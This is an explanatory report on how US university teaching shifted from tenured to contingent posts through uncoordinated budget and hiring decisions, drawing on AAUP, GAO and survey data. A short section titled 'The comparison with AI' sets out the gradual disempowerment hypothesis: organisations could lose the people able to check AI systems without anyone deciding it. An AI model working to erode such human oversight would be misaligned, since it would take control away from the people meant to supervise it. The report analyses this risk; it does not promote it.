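# Human displacement through uncoordinated budget decisions: casual university teaching and AI

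## What happened to permanent university teaching jobs?

Casualization is the shift of a workforce from permanent to temporary, part-time or hourly contracts. In American higher education it took several decades. In 1987, a little over half of US college and university teachers had tenure (a permanent appointment) or were on probation for it. By 2023, the share was under a third. Colleges kept adding teaching posts during those years, but most were outside the tenure system. A leading study of the change found that no one had planned it.

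That history is relevant to whether an institution can lose its human roles without anyone deciding that it should. This matters outside universities because organisations now give AI systems work that they used to pay people to do. If separate cost decisions were enough to thin out one of the best protected professions in the country, they might do the same elsewhere, with AI systems in place of part-time lecturers. How far the comparison holds depends first on what universities lost and how much of it.

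### Kinds of academic appointment

Tenure is a permanent academic appointment that a university can end only for serious cause, such as gross misconduct, or in exceptional circumstances, such as a financial emergency or the closure of a programme. Teachers usually get tenure through a tenure-track post, a probationary appointment that leads to a tenure decision after about six years. University teachers whose posts cannot lead to tenure are called contingent faculty, whether they work full-time or part-time. "Adjunct" usually means a part-time contingent teacher paid by the course.

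These teachers have different duties as well as different contracts. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, interviewed administrators at ten institutions and analysed staff and course records from public institutions in Georgia, North Dakota and Ohio. According to GAO's *Contingent Workforce* (2017), tenured and tenure-track professors generally have duties in teaching, research and "service", which means committee work and other help in running the institution. Full-time contingent teachers teach more courses. At one institution they taught four a semester and had no research or service duties, though elsewhere some advised students, did research or chaired departments. Part-time teachers, the administrators said, generally just teach. So a college that fills a gap with adjuncts can cover the same courses but have fewer people whose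 job includes advising students or sitting on committees.

A university can shed a contingent teacher without dismissing them, by not renewing the contract, but it has to show cause or declare an emergency to remove a tenured professor. Administrators at several public institutions told GAO that they used contingent faculty partly because they could let contracts lapse if state funding fell, whereas a tenured appointment committed them until the professor retired. One full-time teacher told GAO's interviewers that she learned in August that she would have no contract for the autumn semester, too late to find another post.

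Some contingent posts are much less secure than others. Colby (2025), in *Tenure and Contingency in US Higher Education, Fall 2023*, found that about 85% of full-time contingent teachers had renewable contracts of a year or more, while about 76% of part-time ones had nonrenewable contracts of less than a year. (Both percentages exclude teachers without formal faculty status, who make up nearly a quarter of the part-timers.) Some full-time posts come close to tenure. Officials at one North Dakota institution described theirs to GAO as "tenure light": four one-year contracts, a promotion review, and then rolling three-year contracts that the institution can end only for adequate cause. A rising contingent share therefore means that fewer teachers have the full protection of tenure, but not that all the others are hired by the term.

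### The American record since 1987

The standard data series comes from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), where Colby is senior researcher. The AAUP has long argued for tenure, and Colby ends the snapshot by calling for more of it, but the underlying data are federal. They cover teaching posts in nonprofit colleges and universities, excluding medical schools.

| Share of teaching posts | 1987 | 2002 | 2023 |
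|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, tenured | 39.1% | 26.1% | 23.1% |
| Full-time, tenure-track | 14.0% | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Full-time, contingent | 13.8% | 14.3% | 19.7% |
| Part-time (nearly all contingent) | 33.1% | 48.4% | 48.6% |

Full-time tenured and tenure-track posts together went from 53.1% of the total to 31.8%, and contingent posts from about 47% to 68%.

The middle column shows that the change had two phases. Up to 2002, nearly all of the shift was towards part-time teachers, whose share rose by about 15 points while that of full-time contingent teachers hardly changed. After 2002, the part-time share stayed flat, and the share of full-time contingent teachers rose as tenure declined. The familiar picture of a retiring professor replaced by a handful of adjuncts fits the first phase much better than the second. In the second phase, colleges added about 97,000 part-time posts and about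 92,000 full-time contingent ones, the latter from a much smaller base.

The share of teaching posts held by contingent teachers also varies widely by type of institution. In 2023 it was about 51% at the most research-active universities, roughly 60% at four-year colleges that mainly award bachelor's degrees, and about 83% at two-year colleges, which award associate's degrees. Full-time and part-time contingent teachers were about equally common at the most research-active universities, while part-timers alone held 65% of all teaching posts at two-year colleges. Tenured and tenure-track teachers did not hold a majority in any group, although they came within a percentage point or two of one at the most research-active universities.

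### How far to trust the shares

The biggest weakness in the series is that its source changes partway through. The figures up to 2001 are estimates from a sample survey, the National Study of Postsecondary Faculty, while those from 2002 onwards come from a federal census of institutions, the Integrated Postsecondary Education Data System (IPEDS). About three quarters of the fall in the tenured and tenure-track share, 15.8 of 21.3 percentage points, occurs between the 1987 survey and the 2002 census, so some of it could be due to the change of source.

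The change of data source probably doesn't explain much of the fall before 2002. GAO used IPEDS alone for 1995 to 2011 and found that the contingent share rose from 57.6% to 71.6%. Part of that rise came from for-profit colleges, which grew fast in those years and employ almost no one on the tenure track, but the shift was also clear when GAO looked only at four-year public and private nonprofit institutions. The direction of the change therefore seems reliable, but the exact size of the fall before 2002 is much less certain. A smaller break in the data comes in 2012–13, when the Department of Education changed its definition of instructional faculty. GAO declined to compare its 2015 figures with earlier ones because of this change, whereas Colby's series continues across it without a break.

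IPEDS also counts posts, so it counts someone who teaches at three colleges three times. In 2015 part-timers held about 50% of teaching posts in IPEDS. In the Current Population Survey, which counts individuals, about 32% of college teachers worked part-time. Double counting may not explain the whole gap, because the two surveys cover somewhat different sets of institutions. Nobody knows how many teachers hold several posts. Still, half is probably an overestimate of the share of college teachers who work part-time.

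An adjunct with one evening class counts as much in these shares as a professor with five courses a year. GAO could compare posts with courses taught in its three states, where it had records of who taught what. At four-year public institutions, contingent teachers, including graduate students in charge of their own courses, held 55% to 63% of the posts but taught 45% to 54% of the courses. The gap was wider at two-year colleges in North Dakota, where contingent teachers held 72% of the posts and taught 54% of the courses.

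By this measure the headline exaggerates the loss. But weighting courses by credits and enrolment raises contingent teachers' share of the teaching, because they tend to have larger classes at four-year institutions. In Georgia they taught 44.5% of courses but 56.8% of student credit hours, which is more than their share of posts. They were also concentrated in the early years of a degree. In Ohio they taught 74% of first- and second-year undergraduate courses and 53% of later ones.

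Colby's shares exclude graduate assistants because many colleges cannot reliably say which of them teach independently. Leaving them out probably understates how much teaching happens outside the tenure system, and this matters because the number of graduate assistants with teaching or research duties grew by 40% between 2002 and 2023.

Not every part-time post represents a lost permanent one. In the Current Population Survey, 46% of part-time college teachers wanted part-time work, only 10% said they worked part-time because they could find nothing else or because of a seasonal drop in work, and the rest gave other reasons. Some part-time teachers are retired. Others are practising nurses or musicians who teach one specialised course, and a college would have hired them part-time in any decade. The shares include both these people and those who have pieced together a living from adjunct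 work for years.

### Since 2023

The long decline had almost stopped by the early 2020s. AAUP's *Tenure and Contingency in US Higher Education*, the previous edition of the snapshot, put the contingent share at 68% in 2021, the same as Colby's figure for 2023. Over those two years, the tenured share fell from 24% to 23% and the part-time share rose from 48% to 49%. No newer national shares have appeared, and AAUP's *Annual Report on the Economic Status of the Profession Now Available*, a notice from 2026, still gives the 2023 numbers.

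The best evidence for later years is a survey by CUPA-HR, the professional association for human resources staff in higher education. Unglesbee (2026), in *Colleges made deep staff cuts while adding tenure-track faculty last year*, reported from its latest results that the number of tenure-track faculty rose by 7% in 2025, the largest increase since at least 2016. Over the same year, full-time staff fell by 6.6% and part-time staff by 23.9% (staff here are all non-faculty employees, including administrators, professionals and hourly workers). Under pressure from falling enrolment and disrupted federal research funding, colleges cut these staff while adding tenure-track faculty, who had been losing ground for decades.

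One year of growth reverses little of the decline. If the 7% rise applied to every tenured and tenure-track post in Colby's count, and no other kind of teaching post grew, their share would rise from 31.8% to about 33.3%, still well below its 2002 level.

The yearly changes may also be imprecise. CUPA-HR compares only the 950-plus institutions that answered in both years, and its figures for part-time staff have been erratic. An earlier edition of CUPA-HR's *Changes in Workforce Size* recorded an 8% fall in part-time staff in 2024, but by August 2026 the association described the same year as one of "unprecedented expansion", with growth of about 21%. Both cannot be right, and if the 2024 level was too high, some of the 23.9% fall that followed may be a correction. The full-time figures look steadier, although they also reversed sharply after a 6.5% rise in 2024.

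The growth in tenure-track posts did not reach every field either. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* recorded losses at every tenure-track rank in a fixed group of computing departments that it follows from year to year, from 1.1% among associate professors to 6.6% among assistant professors. Cuts have continued, and Moody (2026), in *Some Campuses Announced Massive Personnel Cuts in September*, reported that the University of Utah could eliminate up to 855 positions by summer 2027.

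### Britain and Australia

In the UK, by contrast, the share of academic staff with permanent jobs has risen recently. Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education site Wonkhe, found in official staff statistics that 71.45% had open-ended or permanent contracts in 2024–25, the highest proportion in a decade. The count excludes "atypical" staff, who work for less than four consecutive weeks or on one-off tasks. An open-ended British contract also gives less protection than American tenure, as several years of redundancy programmes have shown.

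At the same time, British universities made their teaching-only lecturers' jobs more secure without giving them research time. Times Higher Education's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce* reports that the permanent share of teaching-only roles rose from 46% in 2014–15 to 65% ten years later.

The Australian Department of Education's *2025 Staff Data* reports that casual workers made up 14.0% of university staff in 2024, measured in full-time equivalents, down from 17.2% in 2015. They still did 64% of the work in teaching-only roles, down from 79%. The department attributes the decline since 2021 to labour law reform, but the largest drop came in 2020, when the pandemic struck. It does not collect headcounts for casual staff, so these figures are not directly comparable with the American ones. The figures from the two countries do show that casualization can rise or fall, even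 in university systems that are short of money.

### The comparison with AI

The university case suggests that something similar could happen with AI. Departments and other units, each managing its own budget, would give an AI system tasks they would otherwise have paid a person to do. Each choice would be small and save money, but no one would add the choices up, and in time the organisation would have too few people with the skill, time and authority to check what the AI does. Some researchers extend the idea to whole societies. Their hypothesis, called gradual disempowerment, is that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover.

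Universities offer a hint of the first step. According to The EDU Ledger's *Faculty Turn to AI to Offset Staffing Cuts and Growing Workloads* (2026), an AAUP report of December 2026 found that teachers were using AI to make up for dwindling resources and worried that they had little say in what technology their institutions bought. In that account, AI is filling gaps left by budget cuts but not displacing anyone. The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if casualization turned out to be a deliberate policy, or if executives are now planning to replace people with AI. It also has to account for the fact that a college that replaces a professor with an adjunct still has a person in the classroom, unlike one that replaces a professor with AI.

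## Did anyone choose this outcome?

The leading study of the question is *Off-Track Profs* (2009), a book by John Cross and Edie Goldenberg, two experienced university administrators. They visited ten elite research universities and concluded that no one there had set out to move teaching off the tenure track. Other scholars think university managers knew they were causing this shift and wanted it.

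Part of the disagreement is about the word "unplanned". It could mean that saving money was not why colleges hired contingent teachers, that no one intended to have so many of them, or that no one could have known how many there were. Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

### Ten elite universities

The publisher's description of the book, which the bookseller Powell's reproduces, lists the ten universities as Berkeley, Illinois, Michigan, Virginia, Washington, Cornell, Duke, MIT, Northwestern and Washington University. Cross and Goldenberg chose them because, if any universities could withstand the pressures on tenure, these should have been able to.

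Black and O'Connor (2009), in *The Ominous Rise of the Adjuncts*, a review of Cross and Goldenberg's book, report that presidents, provosts (the chief academic officers) and deans did not know how much of their institutions' teaching was done off the tenure track. Department chairs knew about appointments in their own departments but not in others. Job titles varied so much between departments that it was hard to tell lecturers from postdoctoral researchers, visiting professors or graduate students. When the federal government asked for figures, the universities hastily put some together, and Cross and Goldenberg called the results "fictitious precision".

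The same universities watched permanent posts much more closely. According to *offtrack / 27* (2009), a blog extract from an Inside Higher Ed article about the book, boards and senior officials might keep tight control of new tenure-track posts while leaving other matters largely to departments. So a department that could not get approval for a professor could often still hire a lecturer.

Cross and Goldenberg write, more cautiously than some summaries of their book suggest, that the growth "is not always the result of conscious policy" and often comes as a by-product of other initiatives (quoted in Lounder, 2015, *An Emerging Grounded Theory of Faculty Hiring Processes in Unionized Comprehensive Universities*). For example, universities competing for famous researchers attracted them partly by offering light teaching loads. Black and O'Connor report that the tenure-track teaching load halved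 over forty years, while the number of tenure-track professors stayed about the same and undergraduate numbers soared. Other teachers had to take the remaining classes. A dean who hires a star professor to gain prestige may not think of the contract as a decision about lecturers.

This evidence has limits. Ten rich universities are a small and unusual sample, and Black and O'Connor suspect that poorer colleges turned to adjuncts more for financial reasons. Cross and Goldenberg were also administrators judging other administrators. Philo Hutcheson, who reviewed their book for the AAUP in *The Toll Road to Contingency*, notes that they had no interest in portraying the universities as exploiters. Provosts also have an obvious motive for saying they didn't know.

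The poor data are stronger evidence that no one chose this outcome. A university aiming for a particular mix of staff would need to know its current mix, and these universities apparently did not. Ernst Benjamin's acceptance of this account is also some evidence for it, because as a former head of the AAUP he had good reason to blame management. In an endorsement on the Powell's page, he wrote that budget systems had increased the reliance on contingent teachers "despite the best of intentions".

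### What deans wanted and what they got

If the outcome was unplanned, the people doing the hiring should be unhappy with it. Kezar and Gehrke's *Values, Practices, and Faculty Hiring Decisions of Academic Leaders* reports the answers of 157 deans and similar officials surveyed in early 2012. All belonged to an association of arts and sciences colleges, and none worked at a two-year college.

Of the 157, 135 said contingent teachers should make up 30% or less of their faculty to meet the needs of the college and its students. Yet 97 said the contingent share at their college had risen over the previous ten years, and only 20 said it had fallen. In Kezar and Gehrke's companion survey of 148 members of a second deans' association, 117 also chose 30% or less.

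Kezar and Gehrke's *Faculty Composition in Four-Year Institutions* (2016) used regression analysis to look for the sources of this mismatch. It reports that colleges employed more contingent teachers than deans thought best, and that this was more closely associated with outside pressures than with the deans' values or their ways of organising hiring. This association can't show causation, and people who regret an outcome may be quick to blame outside pressure. Still, the deans' answers give little sign that they got the staffing they wanted.

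The 157 deans also rated how much various pressures and needs influenced their decisions to hire contingent teachers. Some rows add up to less than 157 because a few deans skipped questions.

| Reason for contingent hiring | No role | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surges in enrolment | 14 | 25 | 37 | 75 |
| Posts to fill at the last minute | 5 | 40 | 44 | 65 |
| Pressure from administration to lower operating costs | 26 | 25 | 40 | 66 |
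| Cover for tenure-track faculty on long leave | 26 | 49 | 45 | 34 |
| Cheaper replacements for retiring tenure-track faculty | 57 | 37 | 27 | 31 |
| Pressure from administration to rely less on tenure-track faculty | 105 | 25 | 15 | 11 |

On average, enrolment surges and last-minute vacancies mattered most. In both cases a class needs a teacher within weeks, which is far too soon for a tenure-track search. When asked about hiring decisions, 83 of the deans said they had little or no time to reflect or gather information, and 6 said they had time.

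Few of them had a plan that covered all the hires together. Only 52 said their campus had a staffing plan, and 41 said the plan dealt with contingent posts. Many also seem to have thought the problem was worse elsewhere. 48 believed they used a smaller proportion of part-timers than similar institutions, while 28 believed they used a larger one. Some were no doubt right, but a dean who thinks this has less reason to worry about the next hire.

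Other answers suggest that the deans did think about their hiring. Only 4 chose the statement that hiring "just seems to happen" without a conscious strategy, and 96 said they could strategise adequately before every hire. This is strange because most of the deans had no time to think, and Kezar and Gehrke call the responses contradictory. One possible explanation is that deans thought hard about each post but had no plan for the total, though the survey did not ask about that directly.

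### The case for a deliberate strategy

*How the University Works* (2008), by the literary scholar Marc Bousquet, makes the best-known case that the outcome was deliberate. Bousquet argues that there is plenty of teaching to do, and that administrators have chosen to have graduate students and adjuncts do it cheaply when they could have created permanent posts. He therefore rejects the idea that permanent jobs are scarce because universities train too many PhDs. His argument also makes Cross and Goldenberg's findings on bad data weaker evidence that nobody chose the outcome, because a manager who just wants cheap, flexible teaching has no target to hit and so doesn't need an accurate count.

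Hearn and Deupree (2013), in *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow?*, quote the higher education researcher James Fairweather, who described the shift as a "conscious choice by academic leaders" to make the faculty cheaper and more responsive to the market. They also argue that departments have lost control over vacancies. From the 1950s through the 1980s, a department could usually expect to replace a retiring professor with another on the tenure track. Since then, they write, control over posts has moved up to deans and provosts, who are often eager to hire in other ways. They give no figures for this. If they are right, decisions about permanent posts were moving towards the people best placed to see the overall effect, which weakens the explanation that the shift came from departments that could see only their own situation.

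Benjamin, in *The Eroding Foundations of Academic Freedom and Professional Integrity*, describes critics of tenure who argued openly for more contingent posts to save money and gain flexibility. An interviewee in The Scientist's *Is tenure worth saving?* gave an example from an administrator's point of view: when demand for Russian falls, a college can replace a Russian teacher on a two-year contract with someone who teaches Arabic or Chinese, but it cannot do that with a tenured professor. Administrators similarly told GAO that they could let contracts lapse when state funding fell.

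Kezar and Gehrke's survey also supports this side. Of the 157 deans, 66 said pressure from administrators to cut costs played a large role in these hires, and another 40 said it played a medium one, about two thirds in all. When asked how their institution had responded to the recession, 69 said it had hired a larger proportion of part-timers. So at least some people meant these hires to save money, whether or not they did.

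Universities hired some contingent teachers for reasons other than money. In *Making the Best of Both Worlds*, a University of Michigan survey of administrators, a third said they valued contingent teachers for their specialised expertise and professional perspectives. *offtrack / 27* reports Cross and Goldenberg's finding that departments at the elite universities did not usually create contingent posts to save money. Cost became a factor later, when officials balked at the expense of converting a post to the tenure track.

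But wanting cheaper teaching is different from wanting fewer tenured professors. In the bottom row of the table, 105 deans said pressure from administrators to rely less on tenure-track faculty played no role, and only 11 said it played a large one. The companion survey gave a similar result, with 94 of 148 respondents saying it played no role and 8 saying it played a large one. If senior administrators had a policy of reducing tenured faculty, they seldom pressed it on the deans who did the hiring.

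Central administrations may not have needed to order departments to replace professors with adjuncts. Hutcheson, summarising Cross and Goldenberg, writes that departments often hired contingent teachers because central administrations would not pay for tenure-track ones. Refusing to pay for a professor is a choice that makes replacement very likely, and a provost can easily foresee that a department with students waiting will hire someone cheaper. Whether to call that a strategy is partly a matter of definition, but a provost who foresees the result is certainly more to blame than one who does not.

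*The 2022 AAUP Survey of Tenure Practices* provides some of the best evidence that colleges replaced permanent posts one by one. The AAUP contacted a random sample of 515 chief academic officers at four-year institutions with a tenure system, and about 53% responded. Of the responding institutions, 53.5% had replaced tenured positions with fixed-term ones in the previous five years, compared with 17.2% in a 2004 federal survey. Someone has to decide what to do with a post when a professor leaves, so this is evidence of many deliberate decisions.

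The survey shows little about the scale of these replacements, because a university that replaced one post counts the same as a university that replaced fifty. Some respondents said that they had also converted fixed-term posts to tenure-track ones over the same period, and others said that the department had asked for the change. The survey also provides some evidence against a deliberate effort to limit tenure. Some colleges limit it explicitly with a quota, which caps the percentage of faculty who can hold tenure. The share of institutions with a formal or informal quota fell from 17.8% in 1988 to 8.6% in 2022, while the tenured share of the faculty was shrinking. Contingent hiring may have made quotas unnecessary, but if colleges were aiming to limit tenure, most did not make that a rule.

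Hutcheson raises a different objection. He is convinced that departments, colleges and central offices did not coordinate their decisions, but he worries that readers will stop there and not ask what beliefs lay behind them. He argues that unplanned processes can still reflect an ideology. He points to the pursuit of prestige through business ties and entrepreneurial research, which critics have attacked since Thorstein Veblen in the early 1900s. He also suspects that gender plays a part, since fields such as school teaching, where many women work, tend to bring in less money than engineering. If departments all rank research above teaching, each will try to hand off its introductory classes, even without coordination.

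Hutcheson's review is too short to test this idea, but the idea helps explain why so many separate decisions pushed in the same direction when they might have partly cancelled out, which pure drift doesn't explain. Tight budgets could have the same effect without any shared ideology. Ideology and drift may also work together. AAUP's *Faculty Adrift* reviews a book by Burgan that blames both a market model of the university and tenured professors who went about their specialised research while the faculty changed around them.

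### Different colleges, different causes

Most of the argument so far concerns four-year colleges, especially elite ones. In *The Contingency Movement*, Hearn, Milan and Lacy (2012) studied individual institutions across American higher education, using data for every second year from 1988 to 2008. They estimated how an institution's shares of part-time and full-time contingent teachers varied with its type, ownership, students and revenue.

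In 1988, for-profit colleges already had a part-time share of faculty about 24 percentage points higher than that of otherwise similar public colleges. A company that opens a college without a tenure system has chosen its staffing model, so it would be odd to call this gap drift.

Among colleges in general, those with a part-time student share 10 percentage points higher tended to have a part-time faculty share about 4 points higher. Poorer colleges also used more part-timers, but the difference was surprisingly small. An extra $10,000 in revenue per student went with a part-time faculty share about 0.6 points lower. Hearn and colleagues still suggest tentatively that, within the more traditional sectors, casualization spread most at colleges under financial and academic stress.

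For full-time contingent teachers, by contrast, revenue per student made no detectable difference. Their share rose steeply from the mid-1990s at the most research-active universities, while it levelled off or fell in every other sector up to 2008. Lack of money is a poor explanation for the growth at the research-active universities. Cross and Goldenberg's view that it was a by-product of the pursuit of research and prestige fits better.

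If managers prefer contingent teachers, one might expect colleges with more administrators per faculty member to have larger shares of them. These colleges did have larger shares of full-time contingent teachers, but smaller shares of part-time ones. Hearn and colleagues warn that the part-time result may be an artefact, since a college needs several part-timers to cover one professor's courses, which inflates the faculty count. Their model also accounts for only about 10% of the variation in full-time contingent shares, compared with 38% for part-time shares. The remaining variation could reflect factors they did not measure, including deliberate policy at individual universities.

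Two dissertations examine comprehensive universities, which mainly teach undergraduates and offer master's degrees. Lounder's study had 28 participants at three unionised ones. He found that chairs, deans and provosts followed rules and reacted to risks as they saw them, rather than weighing up the options and picking the best. Part-time appointments worked as a "release valve" because they avoided the tension over who got to decide that full-time appointments caused.

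Riffe (2018), in *Not a Foregone Conclusion*, used interviews and documents from two regional universities. Riffe is less forgiving and objects to treating changes in the faculty as by-products of larger budget decisions, since hiring decisions are themselves significant budget decisions. That seems right, but it does not settle whether anyone intended the overall change, because an administrator can treat each post as a serious budget decision and still decide on them one at a time.

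The claim that nobody intended the total is therefore well supported for elite universities, where Cross and Goldenberg looked for a plan. It is plausible but less certain for comprehensive universities, and wrong for much of the for-profit sector. For two-year colleges, where contingent teachers are most common, none of these studies clearly shows what leaders intended.

### What leaders could have known

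It is much harder to believe that no one could have known. In *The Status of Non-Tenure-Track Faculty* (1993), the AAUP reported that part-timers held 38% of faculty appointments and full-time contingent teachers another 20%. The AAUP had already published reports on part-time faculty in 1980 and on full-time contingent faculty in 1986. University presidents could have learned from these reports which way the profession was heading.

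Many campuses also had their own figures. In Kezar and Gehrke's survey of 157 deans, 134 said their college tracked how many contingent teachers it hired each semester. 152 said their provost was aware of the make-up of the faculty, but only 49 said the same of their board of trustees.

This seems to conflict with Cross and Goldenberg's account of uninformed provosts, but the surveys came about three years after the book and covered a much wider range of universities, so they could both be accurate. The deans were also answering for their provosts, and a provost could have been "aware" that the contingent share was high and rising without knowing whether it was 45% or 55%. Some numbers were hard to get, such as the count of graduate students teaching independently, which Colby had to leave out.

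Still, universities had the expertise to fix most of these counting problems if they had wanted to. Black and O'Connor report that universities usually took up the issue only when they had to, for instance when adjuncts formed a union or a scandal broke. The exact total seems to be unknown more because of inattention than because of any real obstacle.

Traphagan, an emeritus professor at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in an opinion piece for Higher Ed Dive that administrators have been dismantling tenure "perhaps unintentionally". He thinks this is more harmful than a political attack, which people can see and resist.

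### Telling drift from strategy

Interviews and surveys mostly record what administrators say about their own motives, so budget documents would be better evidence. If a university had a strategy, these documents should contain traces of it, such as a target staffing share in a multi-year plan or a savings estimate that assumes departments will not replace retiring professors. If the change came from drift, they would show approvals for single posts and no running total. Widespread written instructions are unlikely, given the 105 deans who felt no pressure to rely less on tenure-track faculty, but a provost could have kept a target in a spreadsheet that deans never saw.

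Researchers could also follow individual posts after a professor retires to find out who took back the salary, when, and whether they knew how the department would cover the classes. If the central office routinely kept the money and left departments to find temporary teachers in August, that would look like a central policy, with departments improvising in response.

Another test is whether colleges returned to tenure-track hiring when money was available. We would expect them to if they had hired contingent teachers only to get through a crisis, but not if they had a lasting preference for flexible staff. The research universities' rapid growth in full-time contingent posts began in the mid-1990s, when the American economy was booming, which counts against the crisis explanation. However, colleges added tenure-track faculty in 2025 while cutting other staff, which would be odd if they had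 a standing policy of getting rid of tenure.

Finally, if ignorance was the main cause, better information should have changed what universities did. The AAUP's national totals were public by 1993, yet the contingent share kept rising for more than two decades. This is evidence, though not very strong, against ignorance as a full explanation, since a provost can read a national figure and assume the problem is at other universities, as many deans apparently did. A better test would compare hiring at the same universities before and after they began publishing accurate counts of their own.

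## How do separate hiring decisions add up to a result nobody wanted?

Accurate counts might not have been enough to change hiring. A provost who knows exactly what share of teachers are contingent still depends on departments that fill gaps one at a time, often within weeks and with whatever money they have. The rules for vacant posts and the way universities divide their budgets tend to make temporary teachers the easiest to hire.

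### What happens when a professor retires

Illinois State University's *Academic Impact Fund* (2024) describes one university's procedure in detail. Suppose a tenured historian there retires in June. The salary goes into a central fund, and the history department has to ask for the post back. The chair sends a request to the dean, who ranks it against requests from other departments. The provost's office reviews the deans' lists and advises the president, who decides.

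Most hiring approvals come in May, so a request to replace a professor who retires in June has to wait for a smaller round in August. If the president approves the post then, the department spends the academic year searching, and the new professor starts the following August. The university calls this interval a "gap year" and acknowledges that it can last two years. The retired professor's courses still have to start within weeks.

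To cover them, the provost's office gives colleges "instructional capacity" funding, one-year money for temporary teaching. A chair can't promise a permanent salary from one-year money, so the chair hires someone by the course or for the year. This hiring is usually quick. Riffe found that chairs at one of her two regional universities, which she calls River Valley, hired adjuncts on their own, close to the start of term, when they knew how many students had enrolled. A tenure-track hire needed the dean's permission and a search committee.

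If the president turns down the history department's request, the department can ask again the next spring. By then a temporary teacher will have covered the courses for a year at a fraction of the cost, and the request may look less urgent than one from a department that is turning students away. If the president refuses again, the department gets temporary money for another year.

Temporary money has become routine in this way at Illinois State, though the posts involved were contingent teachers' rather than professors'. After budget cuts in the 2017 fiscal year, departments gave up permanent funding for contingent teachers and graduate teaching assistants. The university acknowledges that it has relied on extra temporary funding every year since.

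Other universities have similar rules. UNC Charlotte's *Guidelines on Vacant Faculty Positions, Lapse Salary, & Return of Faculty Positions* for the 2024 fiscal year required a college that wanted a vacant post back to supply three years of enrolment figures and explain why the post was critical. The central academic office had until August 1 to return the post, give it to another unit or hold on to it. The office gained money for as long as the post stayed empty, because it kept at least half of the unspent salary.

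Marquette University's *Policy on Vacated Permanent Faculty and Staff Lines* (2015) gives every vacated permanent post to the provost. If a college gets the post back, it is generally at the rank of assistant professor, the usual starting rank on the tenure track, and the provost's office keeps any leftover salary. Under Bates College's *Line Retention Policy* (2025), a department automatically gets a post back if the teacher leaves within seven years of the post's approval. If the teacher leaves later, the post returns to a common pool. Departments therefore lose the post whenever a long-serving professor retires, though they may win it back.

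There are good reasons for these rules. Before Illinois State created its fund in the mid-1990s, a department that lost a professor had to find its own money to pay for unused leave and replacement teaching, and the provost could not move the post to a department with more students. A university that always refilled each vacant post in the same department would struggle to follow changes in what students want to study.

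The rules also show that central offices can consider incentives. Illinois State, Charlotte and Marquette make an exception for tenure denials, usually letting the college keep the post or its funding. Without the exception, departments would have a reason to give tenure to weak candidates to keep the post. None of the three gives retirements the same protection. At River Valley, the business dean told Riffe that the university had taken several of the college's tenure-track posts to use elsewhere or as "sandbags" against budget cuts.

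### Budgets and responsibility-centered management

A traditional university budget starts from last year's. Oregon State University's *Setting the Stage* describes a central administration that takes a relatively fixed base as given and adds something for inflation. If a department covered its classes cheaply last year and lost the professor's salary from its budget, its next budget starts from the lower figure.

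Under responsibility-centered management (RCM), each college or department keeps the revenue it earns and pays its own costs, including a charge for central services such as information technology. Harvard ran for many years on a similar principle, known as "every tub on its own bottom", and the University of Pennsylvania adopted RCM in 1974. Kelchen (2026), in *Do Responsibility Center Management Budget Models Encourage Entrepreneurship?*, counted 13 public research universities using RCM in 2004–05 and 58 in 2023–24. Many universities use a hybrid, in which the central administration holds back some of the money for shared priorities and for units that can't balance their budgets.

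Under RCM, a college that replaces a professor with adjuncts can keep at least part of the savings. If it hires a professor instead, it commits to paying a salary for decades, even though its tuition income could fall next year. At River Valley, which had just introduced a version of RCM, the arts and sciences dean told Riffe that she requested fewer posts than she thought the college could afford, in case enrolments or budgets fell. This is prudent for one college, but enrolments rarely fall in every college at once, so if each dean holds back a reserve, the university will hire fewer professors than it could safely pay for.

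Cross and Goldenberg criticise RCM because colleges aren't really separate businesses. Hutcheson's review for the AAUP gives the example of engineering colleges, which usually rely on English departments to teach their students introductory composition. If an English department saved money by hiring composition teachers who had no paid time to meet students, some of the harm would fall on the engineering college.

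There is little evidence, however, that RCM has increased contingent hiring. In a second paper, *An Analysis of Academic School Spending in Higher Education* (2026), Kelchen notes that earlier research found some increase in degrees awarded under RCM, but that it is unclear whether greater use of adjuncts contributed. A Virginia Tech study, *The Relationship Between Responsibility Center Management, Faculty Composition, and Faculty Salaries* (2020), found that RCM had no significant effect on assistant professors' pay or their mix by gender and race, but it did not test whether RCM changed the share of contingent faculty.

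Deans may also respond to budget incentives less than the theory predicts. New master's programmes are an obvious way for a college to earn money under RCM, because their students take most of their courses within the college. Yet when Kelchen compared the 58 adopters with 96 public research universities that had not adopted RCM, he found no change in the number or types of master's programmes. In his spending data from more than 100 universities and university systems, covering 2020 to 2024, academic schools that cut personnel in difficult years disproportionately cut non-faculty staff. This suggests that deans did not see professors mainly as an expense.

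The timing also rules out RCM as the main cause of casualization. The part-time share rose fastest before 2002, when few public universities used RCM, and RCM is still rare outside research universities, while contingent shares are highest at two-year colleges. At most, RCM strengthened an existing pressure. Some universities are now giving it up. Temple University's *2025 Review of Budget Model* (2025) recommended leaving RCM, and the university's *One Temple* explains that the system encouraged units to operate independently and proved unsustainable under financial pressure. Neither document says that RCM caused adjunct hiring.

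### A model of the department's choice

A simple model shows how departments can each make a sensible choice and still leave the institution worse off. Suppose a department can replace a retiring professor with temporary teachers. All amounts are per year:

- *s* is the saving that the department keeps.
- *d* is the loss that the department bears alone, for example if fewer students go on to its advanced courses.
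- *c* is the shared cost, such as committee work that someone else must now do or advice that students no longer get.
- *n* is the number of units that split the shared cost equally, including this department.

The department gains if *s* > *d* + *c*/*n*, and the institution loses if *s* < *d* + *c*. Both happen when the saving is larger than the department's share of the cost but smaller than the whole cost.

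The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* (2023) quotes 2021 estimates from the office that oversees the state's community colleges. A full-time teacher cost about $131,000 on average in pay and benefits. A part-time teacher with a full load of 15 credits cost about $45,000, generally without benefits. The saving, *s*, is therefore $86,000. The other values are illustrative assumptions: *d* = 0, *c* = $120,000 and *n* = 40.

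With these values, the department's share of the cost is $120,000 ÷ 40 = $3,000, so it gains $83,000 by replacing the professor. The institution saves $86,000 and loses $120,000, which leaves it $34,000 worse off for each post replaced. The table shows what happens to one department when others face the same choice, compared with a year when nobody replaces anyone.

| What the departments do | This department saves | Its share of the costs | Net result |
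|---|---|---|---|
| Only this one replaces a professor | $86,000 | $3,000 | +$83,000 |
| All 40 replace one | $86,000 | $120,000 | −$34,000 |
| The other 39 do, but this one does not | $0 | $117,000 | −$117,000 |

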